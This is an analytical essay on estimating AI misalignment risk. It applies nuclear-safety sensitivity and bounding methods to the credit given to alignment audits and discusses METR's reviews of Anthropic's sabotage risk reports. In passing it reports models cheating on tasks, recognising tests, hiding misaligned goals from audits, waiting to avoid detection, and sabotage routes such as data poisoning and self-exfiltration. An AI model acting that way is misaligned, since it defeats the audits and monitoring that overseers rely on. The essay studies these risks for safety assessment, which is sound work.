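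Outside review provides an independent estimate of the risk only if the reviewer has other evidence. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes METR as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low. Reviewers working from the report can find errors in its reasoning, but if Claim 1 is wrong, they have the same misleading evidence as Anthropic, so their agreement shouldn't count as a second estimate. METR had extensive non-public data for its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). There, METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

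Anthropic assesses the overall misalignment risk as low, up from very low in its previous report, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company's later stock-market filing, dated 26 October 2026, gives a reason to expect Claim 1 to become harder to defend. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*, Anthropic says in the filing that increasingly capable models have become better at circumventing oversight, including by concealing misaligned objectives, and acknowledges that its monitoring doesn't cover every deployment.

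## Testing whether audit credit decides the result

If Claim 1 becomes harder to defend, anyone relying on a low risk estimate will want to know how much it depends on the audit. They could ask how far the estimate would rise without credit for the audit, or how much of its uncertainty comes from not knowing the detection probability d. These questions can have very different answers. For example, an audit with a long test record may lower the estimate by a factor of 5 but contribute almost nothing to its uncertainty.

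Borgonovo (2008), in *Epistemic Uncertainty in the Ranking and Categorization of Probabilistic Safety Assessment Model*, draws the same distinction for nuclear plants. Importance measures describe how one event or one small change shifts the estimate from a base case. Global sensitivity analysis identifies the inputs whose uncertainty contributes most to the spread of the results.

### Taking the audit away

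One of the most widely used importance measures is risk achievement worth. Borgonovo and Smith, in *Composite Multilinearity, Epistemic Uncertainty and Risk Achievement Worth*, define it as the risk given that some event has happened, divided by the risk in the base case. In the running example, the event is that the audit misses a misaligned model. Setting d to 0 gives

0.005 / 0.001 = 5

For a single audit, risk achievement worth is the same number as the audit credit.

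When an accident requires every event in a chain, the risk achievement worth of each event is 1 divided by its probability. This is 20 for the model being misaligned (1/0.05) and 10 for a missed model causing a catastrophe (1/0.1). Both figures are higher than the audit's because these events are rarer than an audit failure, so assuming that they are certain is a bigger change. This doesn't mean that the audit matters least. An audit could realistically fail completely, for example if the model recognises every test, whereas few people think that a new model is certain to be dangerously misaligned. The measure is more useful for comparing one safeguard with another.

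Two other importance measures can't distinguish between the factors in a single chain. Fussell-Vesely importance is the fraction of the risk that comes from chains containing the event, which is 1 for all three factors here. Differential importance is the fraction of a small change in risk that comes from changing one input. If all three inputs change by the same percentage, each accounts for a third of the change in risk.

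Fussell-Vesely importance becomes informative when there is more than one route to catastrophe. Suppose a route that the audit can't affect, such as deliberate misuse by people, adds a risk of 0.001. The total risk is then 0.002, half of it from the route through a missed model. Without the audit, the total would be 0.006, so the audit divides the total risk by 3. Applying a credit of 5 to the total would therefore overstate the audit's effect. Even a perfect audit would leave a risk of 0.001.

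Developers sometimes discover that a safeguard wasn't working. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed 11-month gap in its classifiers, and its rating for non-novel chemical and biological weapons worsened retroactively. An importance measure is a way to work out the consequences of such a discovery in advance.

### When the importance measure is itself uncertain

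Nuclear analysts often sort components into categories by importance, and Borgonovo cites a scheme with a cut-off of 2 for risk achievement worth. When failure probabilities are uncertain, a component's category is uncertain too. Borgonovo estimates the probability that a component is above the cut-off as the share of simulation draws in which it is. For one audit, risk achievement worth is 1/m, which exceeds 2 when m is below 0.5. This happens in 94% of draws under Beta(4,1), but in 50% under the earlier mixture with Beta(1,4), which assumes an even chance that the trials on seeded models carry over to real ones.

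Categorising components by the mean of the importance measure, which Borgonovo also proposes, doesn't work here because the mean of 1/m under Beta(4,1) is infinite. The later version by Borgonovo and Smith avoids this problem by averaging the risk with the event and the risk in the base case separately, then dividing the first average by the second. For the running example, this gives 5.

They applied their version of the measure to a risk model of NASA lunar missions. The 5th-to-95th percentile ranges of the original measure overlapped so much that a decision maker couldn't confidently tell important events from unimportant ones. The original and their version gave different values once the model included shared unknowns.

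Shared unknowns also make it less clear what removing an audit means. Suppose three audits of the same model share an unknown d with a Beta(4,1) distribution.

| Change | Factor by which the risk rises |
|---|---|
| The developer cancels one audit, calculated with d fixed at 0.8 | 5 |
| The developer cancels one audit, calculated with the shared unknown d | 2.3 |
| One audit takes place and misses a misaligned model | 5 |
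| The method fails completely, so all three audits miss | 35 |

Cancelling one audit raises the chance that a misaligned model gets through only from 0.029 to 0.067, because the other two provide much of the same evidence. A miss by one audit raises the chance that all three miss to 0.143, because a miss, unlike a cancellation, is evidence that the method is poor. The new definition accounts for this evidence by updating the distribution of the inputs when the event happens.

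The last row changes d itself. Borgonovo points out that risk achievement worth applies to events and is not defined for parameters such as d. If a change affects several identical components, the analyst has to model it as a change in the parameter they share. A developer that considers only one audit at a time will miss the possibility that the method fails everywhere.

### The detection probability at which the decision changes

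An audit can have a large effect on the estimate without affecting a decision. Break-even analysis starts from the decision and works back to the value of d that would change it. With one audit, the risk is p × h × (1 − d), which equals a risk threshold T when

d = 1 − T / (p × h)

In the running example, p × h is 0.005. A threshold of 0.002 gives a break-even d of 0.6, and a threshold of 0.0005 gives 0.9. If the threshold is 0.005 or higher, the estimate is acceptable with no audit at all.

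For a decision based on expected risk, the analyst compares the break-even value with the mean of d. Here are the means from the earlier trials:

| Basis for d | Mean of d | Enough for a threshold of 0.002? | Enough for 0.0005? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with human, Jeffreys prior | 0.875 | Yes | No |
| Agent with human, uniform prior | 0.80 | Yes | No |
| The same, with an even chance that the trials carry over | 0.50 | No | No |
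| Agent alone, uniform prior | 0.40 | No | No |

Switching between the two priors changes the audit credit from 5 to 8 but doesn't change either decision, whereas doubt about whether the trials carry over does. At a threshold of 0.002, the estimate is acceptable only if the probability w that they carry over is at least two thirds, since 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.6. People who disagree about the audit can therefore set aside the prior and focus on whether w is at least two thirds.

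The lower threshold, 0.0005, is much harder to meet. With a uniform prior and no doubt that the trials carry over, the audit would need eight catches in a row to reach a mean of 0.9. If the trials might not carry over, no run of catches, however long, would be enough unless w were at least 0.875.

A break-even value of d can also be converted into one for each of the four stages of detection. If the stages are equally reliable, each must work with probability 0.88 to give a d of 0.6, or 0.974 to give a d of 0.9. Staff who know how the company handles bad news may find it easier to judge the probability for one stage than to judge d as a whole.

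The break-even value depends on p and h as well. The next table keeps h at 0.1 and the threshold at 0.002.

| Probability p of misalignment | Risk with no audit | Break-even d |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.002 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.96 |

Each time p doubles, the highest miss probability that meets the threshold halves. Two people with different estimates of p can therefore agree on how good an audit is but disagree on whether it is good enough. The top row is a numerical version of Redwood Research's argument that current assessments aren't critical.

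### How much of the spread comes from the audit

In the running example, d accounts for all of the spread in the risk only because p and h are fixed. A more realistic calculation gives p and h wide distributions too.

Suppose p is log-uniform from 0.005 to 0.5, h is log-uniform from 0.014 to 0.71, d still follows Beta(4,1), and all three are independent. A log-uniform distribution gives equal probability to equal ratios, so p is as likely to be between 0.005 and 0.05 as between 0.05 and 0.5. The medians of p and h are still about 0.05 and 0.1, but their means are higher, at 0.107 and 0.177. The expected risk is therefore 0.0038 with the audit and 0.019 without it, so the audit credit is still 5.

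A simple way to compare the inputs is to move each from its 5th to its 95th percentile while holding the others at 0.05, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Input | 5th to 95th percentile | Risk | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.0063 to 0.40 | 0.00013 to 0.0079 | 63 |
| m | 0.013 to 0.53 | 0.000064 to 0.0026 | 41 |
| h | 0.017 to 0.58 | 0.00017 to 0.0058 | 34 |

These swings are easy to explain, but they use only two points from each distribution, and they don't add up to a total. Variances do, if the analyst works with the logarithm of the risk. The logarithm turns the product into a sum,

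ln R = ln p + ln m + ln h

and the variance of a sum of independent terms is the sum of their variances. A log-uniform distribution from a to b has a log variance of [ln(b/a)]²/12, which is 1.77 for p and 1.28 for h. When d follows Beta(4,1), the log variance of m is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16, or 1.42. The total is 4.48. Uncertainty about p accounts for 39% of it, uncertainty about the audit for 32% and uncertainty about h for 29%.

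If Beta(80,20), the result of 79 catches in 98 trials, replaces Beta(4,1), the log variance of m falls to 0.04 and the audit's share falls to about 1%. The audit credit is still 5, because the mean of d is still 0.8. Dropping this audit would multiply the risk by 5, but learning its exact detection probability would hardly narrow the estimate. The developer should keep running the audit and focus its research on p and h.

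The 1% figure assumes that Beta(80,20) captures all of the analyst's uncertainty about d. If there is only a 50% chance that the 98 trials carry over, and d otherwise follows Beta(1,4), the audit's share rises to 15% and the credit falls to 2. The audit's share may therefore be small only because the analyst left the main source of uncertainty out of the model.

An audit can also have a low credit but account for a large share of the variance of log risk. Suppose an audit has a 90% chance of being useless, with m = 1, and a 10% chance of being superb, with m = 0.001. The mean of m is 0.9, so the credit is only 1.1. But the two possible values of m differ by a factor of 1,000, and the audit accounts for 58% of the variance. Removing the audit would raise the estimated risk by only about 11%, so the large share does not show that the low estimate depends on the audit.

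A large variance share also doesn't show that d is worth learning, because that depends on whether knowing d could change a decision.

### Why risk and log risk give different rankings

The useless-or-superb audit gets such a large share because logarithms magnify differences between small numbers. Cutting m from 0.2 to 0.02 removes 90% of the risk, and cutting it from 0.2 to 0.002 removes 99%. These reductions are close on the ordinary scale, but the larger one lowers log risk twice as much.

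Sobol indices can divide up the variance on either scale. They are named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. The first-order index of an input x is

S = Var(E[R | x]) / Var(R)

The first-order index of an input x is the fraction of the variance that an analyst would expect to remove by learning x alone. The total index is the fraction that would remain, on average, if the analyst learned every input except x. The difference between the two comes from interactions, in which the effect of one input depends on the value of another.

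For a product of independent inputs, a short calculation gives both. Let c² be an input's variance divided by the square of its mean. It is 1.35 for p, 0.67 for m and 1.04 for h. The variance of R, divided by the square of its mean, is

(1 + 1.35) × (1 + 0.67) × (1 + 1.04) − 1 ≈ 7.0

An input's first-order index is its c² divided by this total, so the audit's is 0.67 / 7.0, or just under 10%. To get the total index, the analyst multiplies the first-order index by the value of 1 + c² for each of the other inputs.

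| Input | Share of variance of log risk | First-order index for risk | Total index for risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 39% | 19% | 66% |
| m | 32% | 10% | 46% |
| h | 29% | 15% | 58% |

The audit ranks second for log risk and last for risk. Much of its log variance comes from draws in which the audit is nearly perfect and m is close to 0. On the ordinary scale, those draws all give a risk near 0, so they barely differ. Similarly, the audit's swing had a larger ratio than h's swing but covered a smaller range of actual risks.

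The first-order indices for risk add up to 44%. The other 56% of the variance comes from interactions, because risk is a product and a high value of m raises it much more when p and h are also high. The total indices add up to more than 100% because each interaction counts towards every input involved. Log risk has no interactions here, so its first-order indices add up to 100%.

Log risk is the natural choice for estimating the risk's order of magnitude, but the ordinary scale is better when a decision depends on expected risk, because an error that raises the risk from 0.001 to 0.01 matters far more than one that raises it from 0.00001 to 0.0001. An analyst who reports that the audit contributes a third of the uncertainty needs to say which scale they used.

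Borgonovo's delta doesn't require that choice. It compares the distribution of the risk before and after learning an input. The analyst takes half the area between the two density curves, then averages over the values the input might have. Delta is 0 if learning the input never changes the distribution, and it can't exceed 1.

Suppose, for example, that p is fixed, m is 0.1 with probability 0.8 and 0.6 with probability 0.2, and h is independently 0.05 with probability 0.8 and 0.3 with probability 0.2. The product m × h has three possible values.

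| Value of m × h | Overall probability | Probability if m is 0.1 | Probability if m is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.64 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.18 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.2 |

Half the sum of the absolute differences from the overall probabilities is 0.16 if m is 0.1 and 0.64 if m is 0.6. Delta is therefore 0.8 × 0.16 + 0.2 × 0.64, or 0.256. Taking logarithms would change the three values but not their probabilities, so delta would stay the same. But deltas don't add up to a total, and a delta of 0.256 is harder to explain than a percentage of variance.

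### When the inputs depend on each other

Dependence between inputs also changes the rankings. In the independent example just given, m and h each have a first-order Sobol index of one third for risk, and the last third comes from their interaction. If the high values instead always occur together, as in the earlier example where both came from the model's capability, learning m also reveals h and so determines the risk. Both indices then rise to 100%, although neither input's distribution has changed. Each index now includes what an input reveals about the others, so the indices no longer divide the variance into shares.

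The same effect can change the ranking of the inputs in the log-uniform example. If ln m and ln h have a correlation of 0.5 and a roughly linear relationship, learning m removes about 53% of the variance of log risk, learning h removes 51%, and learning p removes 30%. Uncertainty about p, the largest contributor without the correlation, becomes the smallest. The correlation also raises the total variance from 4.48 to 5.83.

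Delta remains well defined when inputs are dependent, but an input's delta then also reflects its dependence on other inputs. To estimate the effect of a better audit, an analyst should change m directly and hold h fixed, because improving the audit won't make a missed model less capable.

### Nine models of AI-enabled cyberattacks

The clearest application of these methods to AI risk concerns cyberattacks rather than audits. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Murray, Quarks and colleagues built nine risk models, covering attacks from phishing by amateurs to espionage by governments. Each model calculates an expected annual loss in dollars by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The researchers estimated this loss for attackers with no useful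 AI, with the best AI then available, and with AI capable of every task in the two benchmarks they used.

For a model of ransomware attacks on small businesses, nine cybersecurity experts gave a best guess and a range for each factor, discussed their answers and then estimated again. This took so much effort that the team used simulated experts for the other eight models. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five invented professional profiles and asked it for estimates under each. A human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

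The team fitted distributions to the answers and ran a Monte Carlo simulation. In each repetition, they picked one expert at random and drew every factor from that expert's distributions, which kept a pessimist's high estimates together. Drawing each factor from a different expert would mix pessimists with optimists and tend to understate the chance that every factor is bad at once. Drawing a separate failure probability for each of two identical valves is the same mistake.

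Murray and colleagues then calculated Borgonovo's delta for the four factors in every model at all three levels of AI capability. No single factor was enough to explain the distribution of the total risk. They conclude that all four contribute similarly to the uncertainty.

The sampling method could account for part of that similarity. Each repetition takes all four factors from the same expert, so a very high value for one suggests that the simulation picked a pessimist, which is evidence about the other three. Some of each factor's delta may therefore come from general disagreement between experts. Calculating the deltas separately for each expert would show how much.

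The simulated experts are another reason for caution, because quantities might have accounted for more of the spread if human experts had provided the estimates for all nine models. On the ransomware model, the human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about probabilities. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but some of their quantities were up to 70% lower, and they disagreed with each other less than the human experts did.

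The study also measures how much each factor raises the risk when attackers gain access to AI, using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total among its causes. For a product, a factor's Shapley value is the logarithm of the ratio by which that factor changes. No factor consistently ranked first by this measure either, although the number of attempts per attacker never did. These results are separate from the deltas, because a factor could be certain to double and still add nothing to the spread. Similarly, a thoroughly tested audit can have a large credit but account for very little of the variance.

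None of the four factors represents an audit or any other safeguard on the AI. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous capabilities, because even the leading models are still vulnerable to jailbreaks (prompts that get around their restrictions). They suggest adding a factor for access as safeguards improve. Leaving it out has the same effect as setting it to 1, as an analyst does with m when an audit gets no credit. The study therefore provides no evidence about how much of the spread in a misalignment estimate comes from d. Murray and colleagues also advise against using the study's exact numbers for decisions.

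### METR's review as a sensitivity test

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 gives no number for d. It concludes that the risk of the model's own actions contributing significantly to a later catastrophe is "very low but not negligible". Its four main claims correspond roughly to the factors in R = p × m × h. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) rated each claim in the 3 March version and tested the conclusion against doubts about d.

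| Anthropic's claim | Closest factor | METR's rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Current training is relatively unlikely to produce dangerous, consistently pursued goals | p | Agree |
| 2. The alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals | The clean audit | Agree |
| 3. The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | m | Uncertain |
| 4. Limits on hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult under monitoring | h | Agree |
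| The overall risk is very low but not negligible | R | Agree |

METR found significant issues with the reasoning behind Claim 3, but it found no critical issues. It defines a significant issue as one that creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim without affecting the report's key conclusion, and a critical issue as one that would affect that conclusion. METR therefore judged that the overall risk would still be very low if the assessment were less sensitive than Anthropic believed. This is a break-even analysis without numbers, so nobody can use it to calculate how low d could go before the conclusion changed.

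METR had two main reasons to doubt the assessment. First, it expects models to recognise artificial test scenarios, and it found no in-depth analysis of how this affects their behaviour. Second, the assessment missed some misbehaviour. For example, METR recorded 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on its tasks, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5, though it used different set-ups and checks for the two models. METR considered the missed behaviours much less serious than a dangerous hidden goal, but took them as a sign that others might have gone unnoticed.

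The doubt did affect some intermediate conclusions. Anthropic lists eight pathways by which sabotage could lead to catastrophe. METR thinks the arguments about three of them are weaker because they rely on the alignment assessment, and it only "mostly" agreed that these three contribute little risk. The three are deliberately poor work on safety research, poisoning the training data of future models, and manipulating government decisions. METR fully agreed about the other five, which include inserting hidden weaknesses into code and a model copying itself out of the company.

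Since METR accepted the conclusion without accepting Claim 3, other evidence must have supported it. Part of that evidence was the prior. METR mostly agreed with Claim 1 in the 11 February version, but objected that Anthropic's argument concentrated on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, when misalignment could also arise in other stages of training. After Anthropic revised the report, METR dropped that objection and agreed with Claim 1, but it still had doubts about Claim 3.

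The prior depends on detection, though, because Anthropic bases it partly on the absence of warning signs in earlier models, as it does in the August report. METR also thought the changes in scale and training since Opus 4.5 were plausibly too large for that model's behaviour to provide strong assurance about Opus 4.6.

The case also relied on limits on the model's abilities. METR agreed with Claim 4, but its second major objection was that Anthropic had very little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do alone. The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, none of whom ultimately believed that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had originally given more positive answers but changed them after Anthropic followed up, and METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them. METR also had its own measurements of how long a software task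 the model could complete, but it doesn't state how much they contributed to its agreement.

METR (2026) is most direct about how evidence from outside the report affected its conclusion. It writes that it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of its capabilities. The lack of incidents is evidence about whether the model is misaligned, and the lack of such demonstrations is evidence about how much harm it could do.

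The running example illustrates how much a few weeks without a visible incident lower the risk estimate. Suppose the audit gets no credit, so the probability of misalignment is 0.05. Let s be the probability that a misaligned model would have caused a visible incident by now. If none has happened, the earlier formula for a clean audit applies, with 1 − s in place of m and no false alarms. With h still at 0.1, the risk falls from 0.005 to 0.0026 if s is 0.5, but only to 0.0045 if s is 0.1. The incident-free period would be as reassuring as a clean audit with a miss probability of 0.2 if s were 0.8.

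That seems too high for the models that matter most. Anthropic acknowledges that a misaligned model might do nothing, or act only in ways that stay unnoticed for many months after release, to avoid being caught. Anthropic considers this strategy very unlikely in current models without earlier failures that would give a warning. But a model that holds back long enough to pass the audit is also more likely to behave well in its first weeks of public use, so if the audit misses the problem, early public use may miss it too. A developer deciding whether to release a model also has no evidence from public use yet.

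In its review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) writes that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion of very low risk if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence that Opus 4.6 couldn't do such research, including METR's own evaluations and the absence of public reports of the model automating any key field. In the sabotage review, METR said only that it would have been less confident without the outside evidence. Neither review shows what METR would have concluded if it had given the alignment assessment no credit.

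## Setting bounds when no distribution can be defended

METR stated its doubts about Anthropic's alignment assessment in words, and turning doubts like these into a distribution for the detection probability d requires choices that the evidence doesn't settle. The only data behind Beta(4,1) are three caught saboteurs, and the rest comes from the prior. One objection to the whole approach is that it adds invented numbers to a guess and reports the result as knowledge.

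### Invented precision

The objection is strongest for the tail. Suppose an analyst can defend a mean of 0.2 for the miss probability m, but nothing else about its distribution. The mean is enough to give the chance that a single audit misses. For three audits that share the same m, the chance that all of them miss is 0.008 if m is exactly 0.2, and 0.029 if the detection probability, 1 − m, follows Beta(4,1). It is 0.2 if the method has a 0.2 chance of being useless and otherwise never misses. The choice among these three distributions changes the answer by a factor of up to 25, even though they have the same mean.

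Giving unknown quantities uniform distributions can imply knowledge that analysts don't have. Guarro (2014), in *Open Conceptual Questions in the Application of Uncertainty Analysis in PRA Logic*, discusses an example in which A lies between 0.2 and 0.4, B lies between 0.3 and 0.5, and nobody knows anything else about them. Their product must lie between 0.06 and 0.2. Many analysts would follow Laplace's principle of insufficient reason and give A and B uniform distributions. If A and B are also independent, the product's distribution peaks in the middle, which implies that extreme products are unlikely, though the analysts started with no such information. As Guarro points out, they can't claim complete ignorance of A, B and the product all at once, because the distributions of A and B determine that of the product.

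The four stages of detection raise the same problem, because two calculations meant to represent ignorance give different audit credits. A uniform distribution for d has a mean of 0.5, which gives a credit of 2. Independent uniform distributions for the four stages give d a mean of 0.5⁴, or 0.0625, and a credit of 1.07.

*What Monte Carlo methods cannot do* (1996) argues that simulation needs either a lot of data or assumptions in place of data. *Different methods are needed to propagate ignorance and variability* (Ferson and Ginzburg, 1996) argues that using two loops to separate chance from lack of knowledge doesn't avoid this problem, because the outer loop often requires unjustified assumptions too.

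### Intervals

Interval arithmetic uses only the lowest and highest defensible value of each input. Suppose p is between 0.01 and 0.1, m between 0.05 and 0.6, and h between 0.05 and 0.2. The risk rises with each input, so its limits are

lowest: 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000025

highest: 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.012

The highest value is 480 times the lowest. The ranges of p, m and h contribute factors of 10, 12 and 4, so the audit term, m, contributes the most. Narrowing m to between 0.1 and 0.3 would reduce the ratio to 120.

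These limits hold however the inputs depend on each other. They also avoid the problem with multiplying 95th percentiles, because the ends of an interval have no probabilities attached. But the limits are reliable only if the ranges contain the true values. If m could really be 0.9, the risk could be 0.018.

The choice of distribution over the same ranges can change the conclusion. With independent uniform distributions, the expected risk is 0.0022, and there is only about a 5% chance that the risk is above 0.006. With log-uniform distributions, the expected risk is 0.0009. If the risk threshold is 0.002, the first estimate is too high and the second is acceptable, and the ranges give no reason to prefer either. The interval includes values on both sides of the threshold, which shows that the ranges alone can't determine whether the risk is acceptable.

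### Probability boxes

Analysts usually know more than a range but less than a full distribution. A probability box, or p-box, represents this knowledge with two cumulative curves. For every value x, one curve gives the lowest defensible probability that the quantity is at most x, and the other gives the highest. The true distribution could be any that fits between them. In *Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures*, Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues (2003) treat an exact distribution as the special case where the curves coincide, and an interval as the special case where the analyst knows only the range.

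Suppose an analyst puts half the probability on m being at most 0.2, 45% on it being between 0.2 and 0.6, and 5% on it being higher, but won't say how the probability is spread within each part. The chance that m is at most 0.4 is then somewhere between 0.5 and 0.95. Moving all the probability to the bottom of each part gives the lowest mean, and moving it to the top gives the highest:

lowest: 0.5 × 0 + 0.45 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.12

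highest: 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.45 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.42

If p is 0.05 and h is 0.1, the expected risk is between 0.0006 and 0.0021, and the audit credit is between 2.4 and 8.3.

Ferson and colleagues describe how Walley interprets a probability range in terms of bets. This analyst would pay up to 12 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the audit misses a misaligned model, and would sell the ticket for 42 cents or more. At prices in between, the analyst would not trade.

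The same approach can handle unknown links between inputs. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling Dempster-Shafer theory and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues) reviews methods for cases where analysts have little or no information about dependence. In the earlier example with two possible values each for m and h, the expected risk was 0.00075 if the high values never coincided and 0.0020 if they always did. An analyst who knows nothing about the link between m and h can report those two figures as bounds.

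P-boxes still require judgement. Ferson and colleagues say that directly assumed inputs are probably the easiest kind to get and the hardest to defend. The analyst's 50%, 45% and 5% are assumptions of that kind, though a full distribution would need more of them.

### A bound from one statement of confidence

Conservative Bayesian inference needs even less from the analyst. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) traces the problem to the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in the early 1990s. Its main protection software was supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands. Experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence, but a review of the whole plant showed that one failure in 1,000 would be acceptable. At one stage, the reasoning seemed to be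 that assessors who were reasonably confident in the stricter figure could treat the looser one as true.

To see when this is valid for an audit, suppose an analyst will say only that m is at most y, with confidence 1 − α. The worst distribution consistent with that statement puts the probability 1 − α at y, the highest value it allows, and the remaining α at 1, where the audit never catches anything. The mean of m therefore satisfies

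E[m] ≤ α + (1 − α)y

With 95% confidence that m is at most 0.05, the bound is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0975. This guarantees an audit credit of about 10, compared with 20 if m were known to be 0.05. Even with 95% confidence that the audit was perfect (y = 0), the bound would be 0.05, so 95% confidence can never justify a credit above 20. A credit of 100 requires more than 99% confidence. For the reactor software, Bishop and colleagues calculate that an assessor would need 99.91% confidence that the failure probability is at most one in 10,000 to justify treating it as one in 1,000.

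The bound applies to one audit, and squaring it for two would be wrong. If two audits share the same m, the worst-case chance that both miss is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05² = 0.052, whereas squaring the bound gives 0.0975² = 0.0095. The 5% doubt acts like a probability that the method always misses, which repeating the audit cannot reduce.

### Adding successful trials

The bound improves quickly if the audit then passes representative trials. A useless audit can't catch anything, so a single catch rules out m = 1. Bishop and colleagues show that the worst distribution still has two points, one at y and the other at a value below 1 that depends on the number of successes. Applying their formula to the audit, with 95% prior confidence that m is at most 0.05, gives these results:

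| Catches without a miss | Upper bound on mean m | Guaranteed credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0975 | 10.3 |
| 1 | 0.062 | 16.1 |
| 3 | 0.055 | 18.1 |
| 10 | 0.052 | 19.3 |

The trials raise the analyst's confidence above 95%, so y, rather than the original doubt, now limits the credit. The bound can't fall below 0.05 however many catches follow, because the worst case places no probability below y.

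Bishop and colleagues can get past this limit if the expert assigns some probability to the software having no faults. That might be reasonable for a simple program with a formal proof of correctness. There is no comparable reason to think that an alignment audit can never miss.

This table applies only if the trials are additional to the evidence that produced the 95% and represent the cases in which the audit will be used. An analyst who based the 95% on the three saboteurs can't count them again. If the 5% doubt is about whether seeded models resemble naturally misaligned ones, catching more seeded models barely reduces it, and the bound stays near 0.0975.

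The formula also assumes that the trials are independent given m. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) relaxes this assumption. Its method starts with an assessor's partial beliefs about the failure probability and the correlation between tests. Among the priors consistent with those beliefs, it finds the one that gives the least confidence after a run of successes. The method would suit audits in which runs on similar models tend to succeed or fail together.

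### The chance of a flawed argument

The same reasoning applies to a whole risk estimate. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a calculated probability of catastrophe is conditional on the calculation being sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

In their example, a report estimates the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report's argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is one in 1,000, the total risk is just over one in a million. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility of a flaw. The conservative bound has the same form, where α is the chance of a flaw and a flaw is assumed to make a miss certain.

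This matters more when the calculated risk is smaller. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the case for an audit is flawed and the audit is useless, in which case the running example's risk returns to 0.005. An estimate of 0.001 then rises only to 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.005 = 0.0012. But an estimate of 0.00001, based on a credit of 500, rises to 0.00026, which is 26 times as high.

Ord and colleagues offer some evidence on how often arguments fail. They cite an estimate, based on a statistical model, that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all journals faced the same scrutiny as the top ones. They also discuss a safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in the United States, which put one risk below two in a billion a year. The argument took about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error in each would give a 0.3%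 chance of a flaw somewhere. It did contain a flaw, because it treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety without accounting for the fact that nobody would be alive to observe the Earth's destruction. The collider had run for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom corrected this. They estimated the risk at below one in a trillion a year, so a flawed argument can still have a correct conclusion.

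The mistakes can occur in the theory, the model or the calculation. For an audit, the theory might be that dangerous goals leave detectable signs. The model includes R = p × m × h and the distributions chosen for it. A calculation error might be code that draws a new d for each audit when all the audits share the same d. A wider distribution for d would help only if the mistake was a poor choice of distribution.

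### Whether the worst case is too pessimistic

One objection is that the bound puts all of the doubt at m = 1, which treats a 5% chance that an audit is worse than expected as a 5% chance that it is useless. This could make every audit look worthless. Bishop and colleagues partly agree, and consider the bound too conservative for practical use when it rests only on prior beliefs.

Replacing Beta(4,1) with a single statement of confidence can lose a lot of information. The statement that gives the lowest bound on the mean of m is that m is at most 0.33 with 80% confidence. That bound is 0.465, compared with a mean of 0.2 under Beta(4,1), and the credit falls from 5 to 2.2. An analyst who can defend Beta(4,1) shouldn't replace it with a single statement of confidence.

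For very large credits, though, the reply is less convincing. If the audit would catch half of misaligned models even in the bad case, then with 95% confidence that m is at most 0.05, the bound becomes 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0725, and the guaranteed credit rises from 10 to 14. This change can at most double the credit, whatever the values of y and α. The limit for 95% confidence would be 40 instead of 20, which is still well short of 100. The size of the doubt therefore matters more than the assumption that the audit would be completely useless.

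Modest credits can also be justified in the worst case. In the running example, a threshold of 0.002 requires a mean m of at most 0.4, and 64% confidence that m is at most 0.05 guarantees this. The stricter threshold of 0.0005 requires about 95% confidence.

Ord and colleagues answer a related objection, that doubt about an argument could lower the estimated risk as easily as raise it. They accept this in general but not for extremely low estimates, because almost any alternative is higher. An audit credit of 5 is not extreme, so an analyst who doubts it should also consider that the audit may be better than expected, but a credit of 500 leaves little room for the audit to be better.

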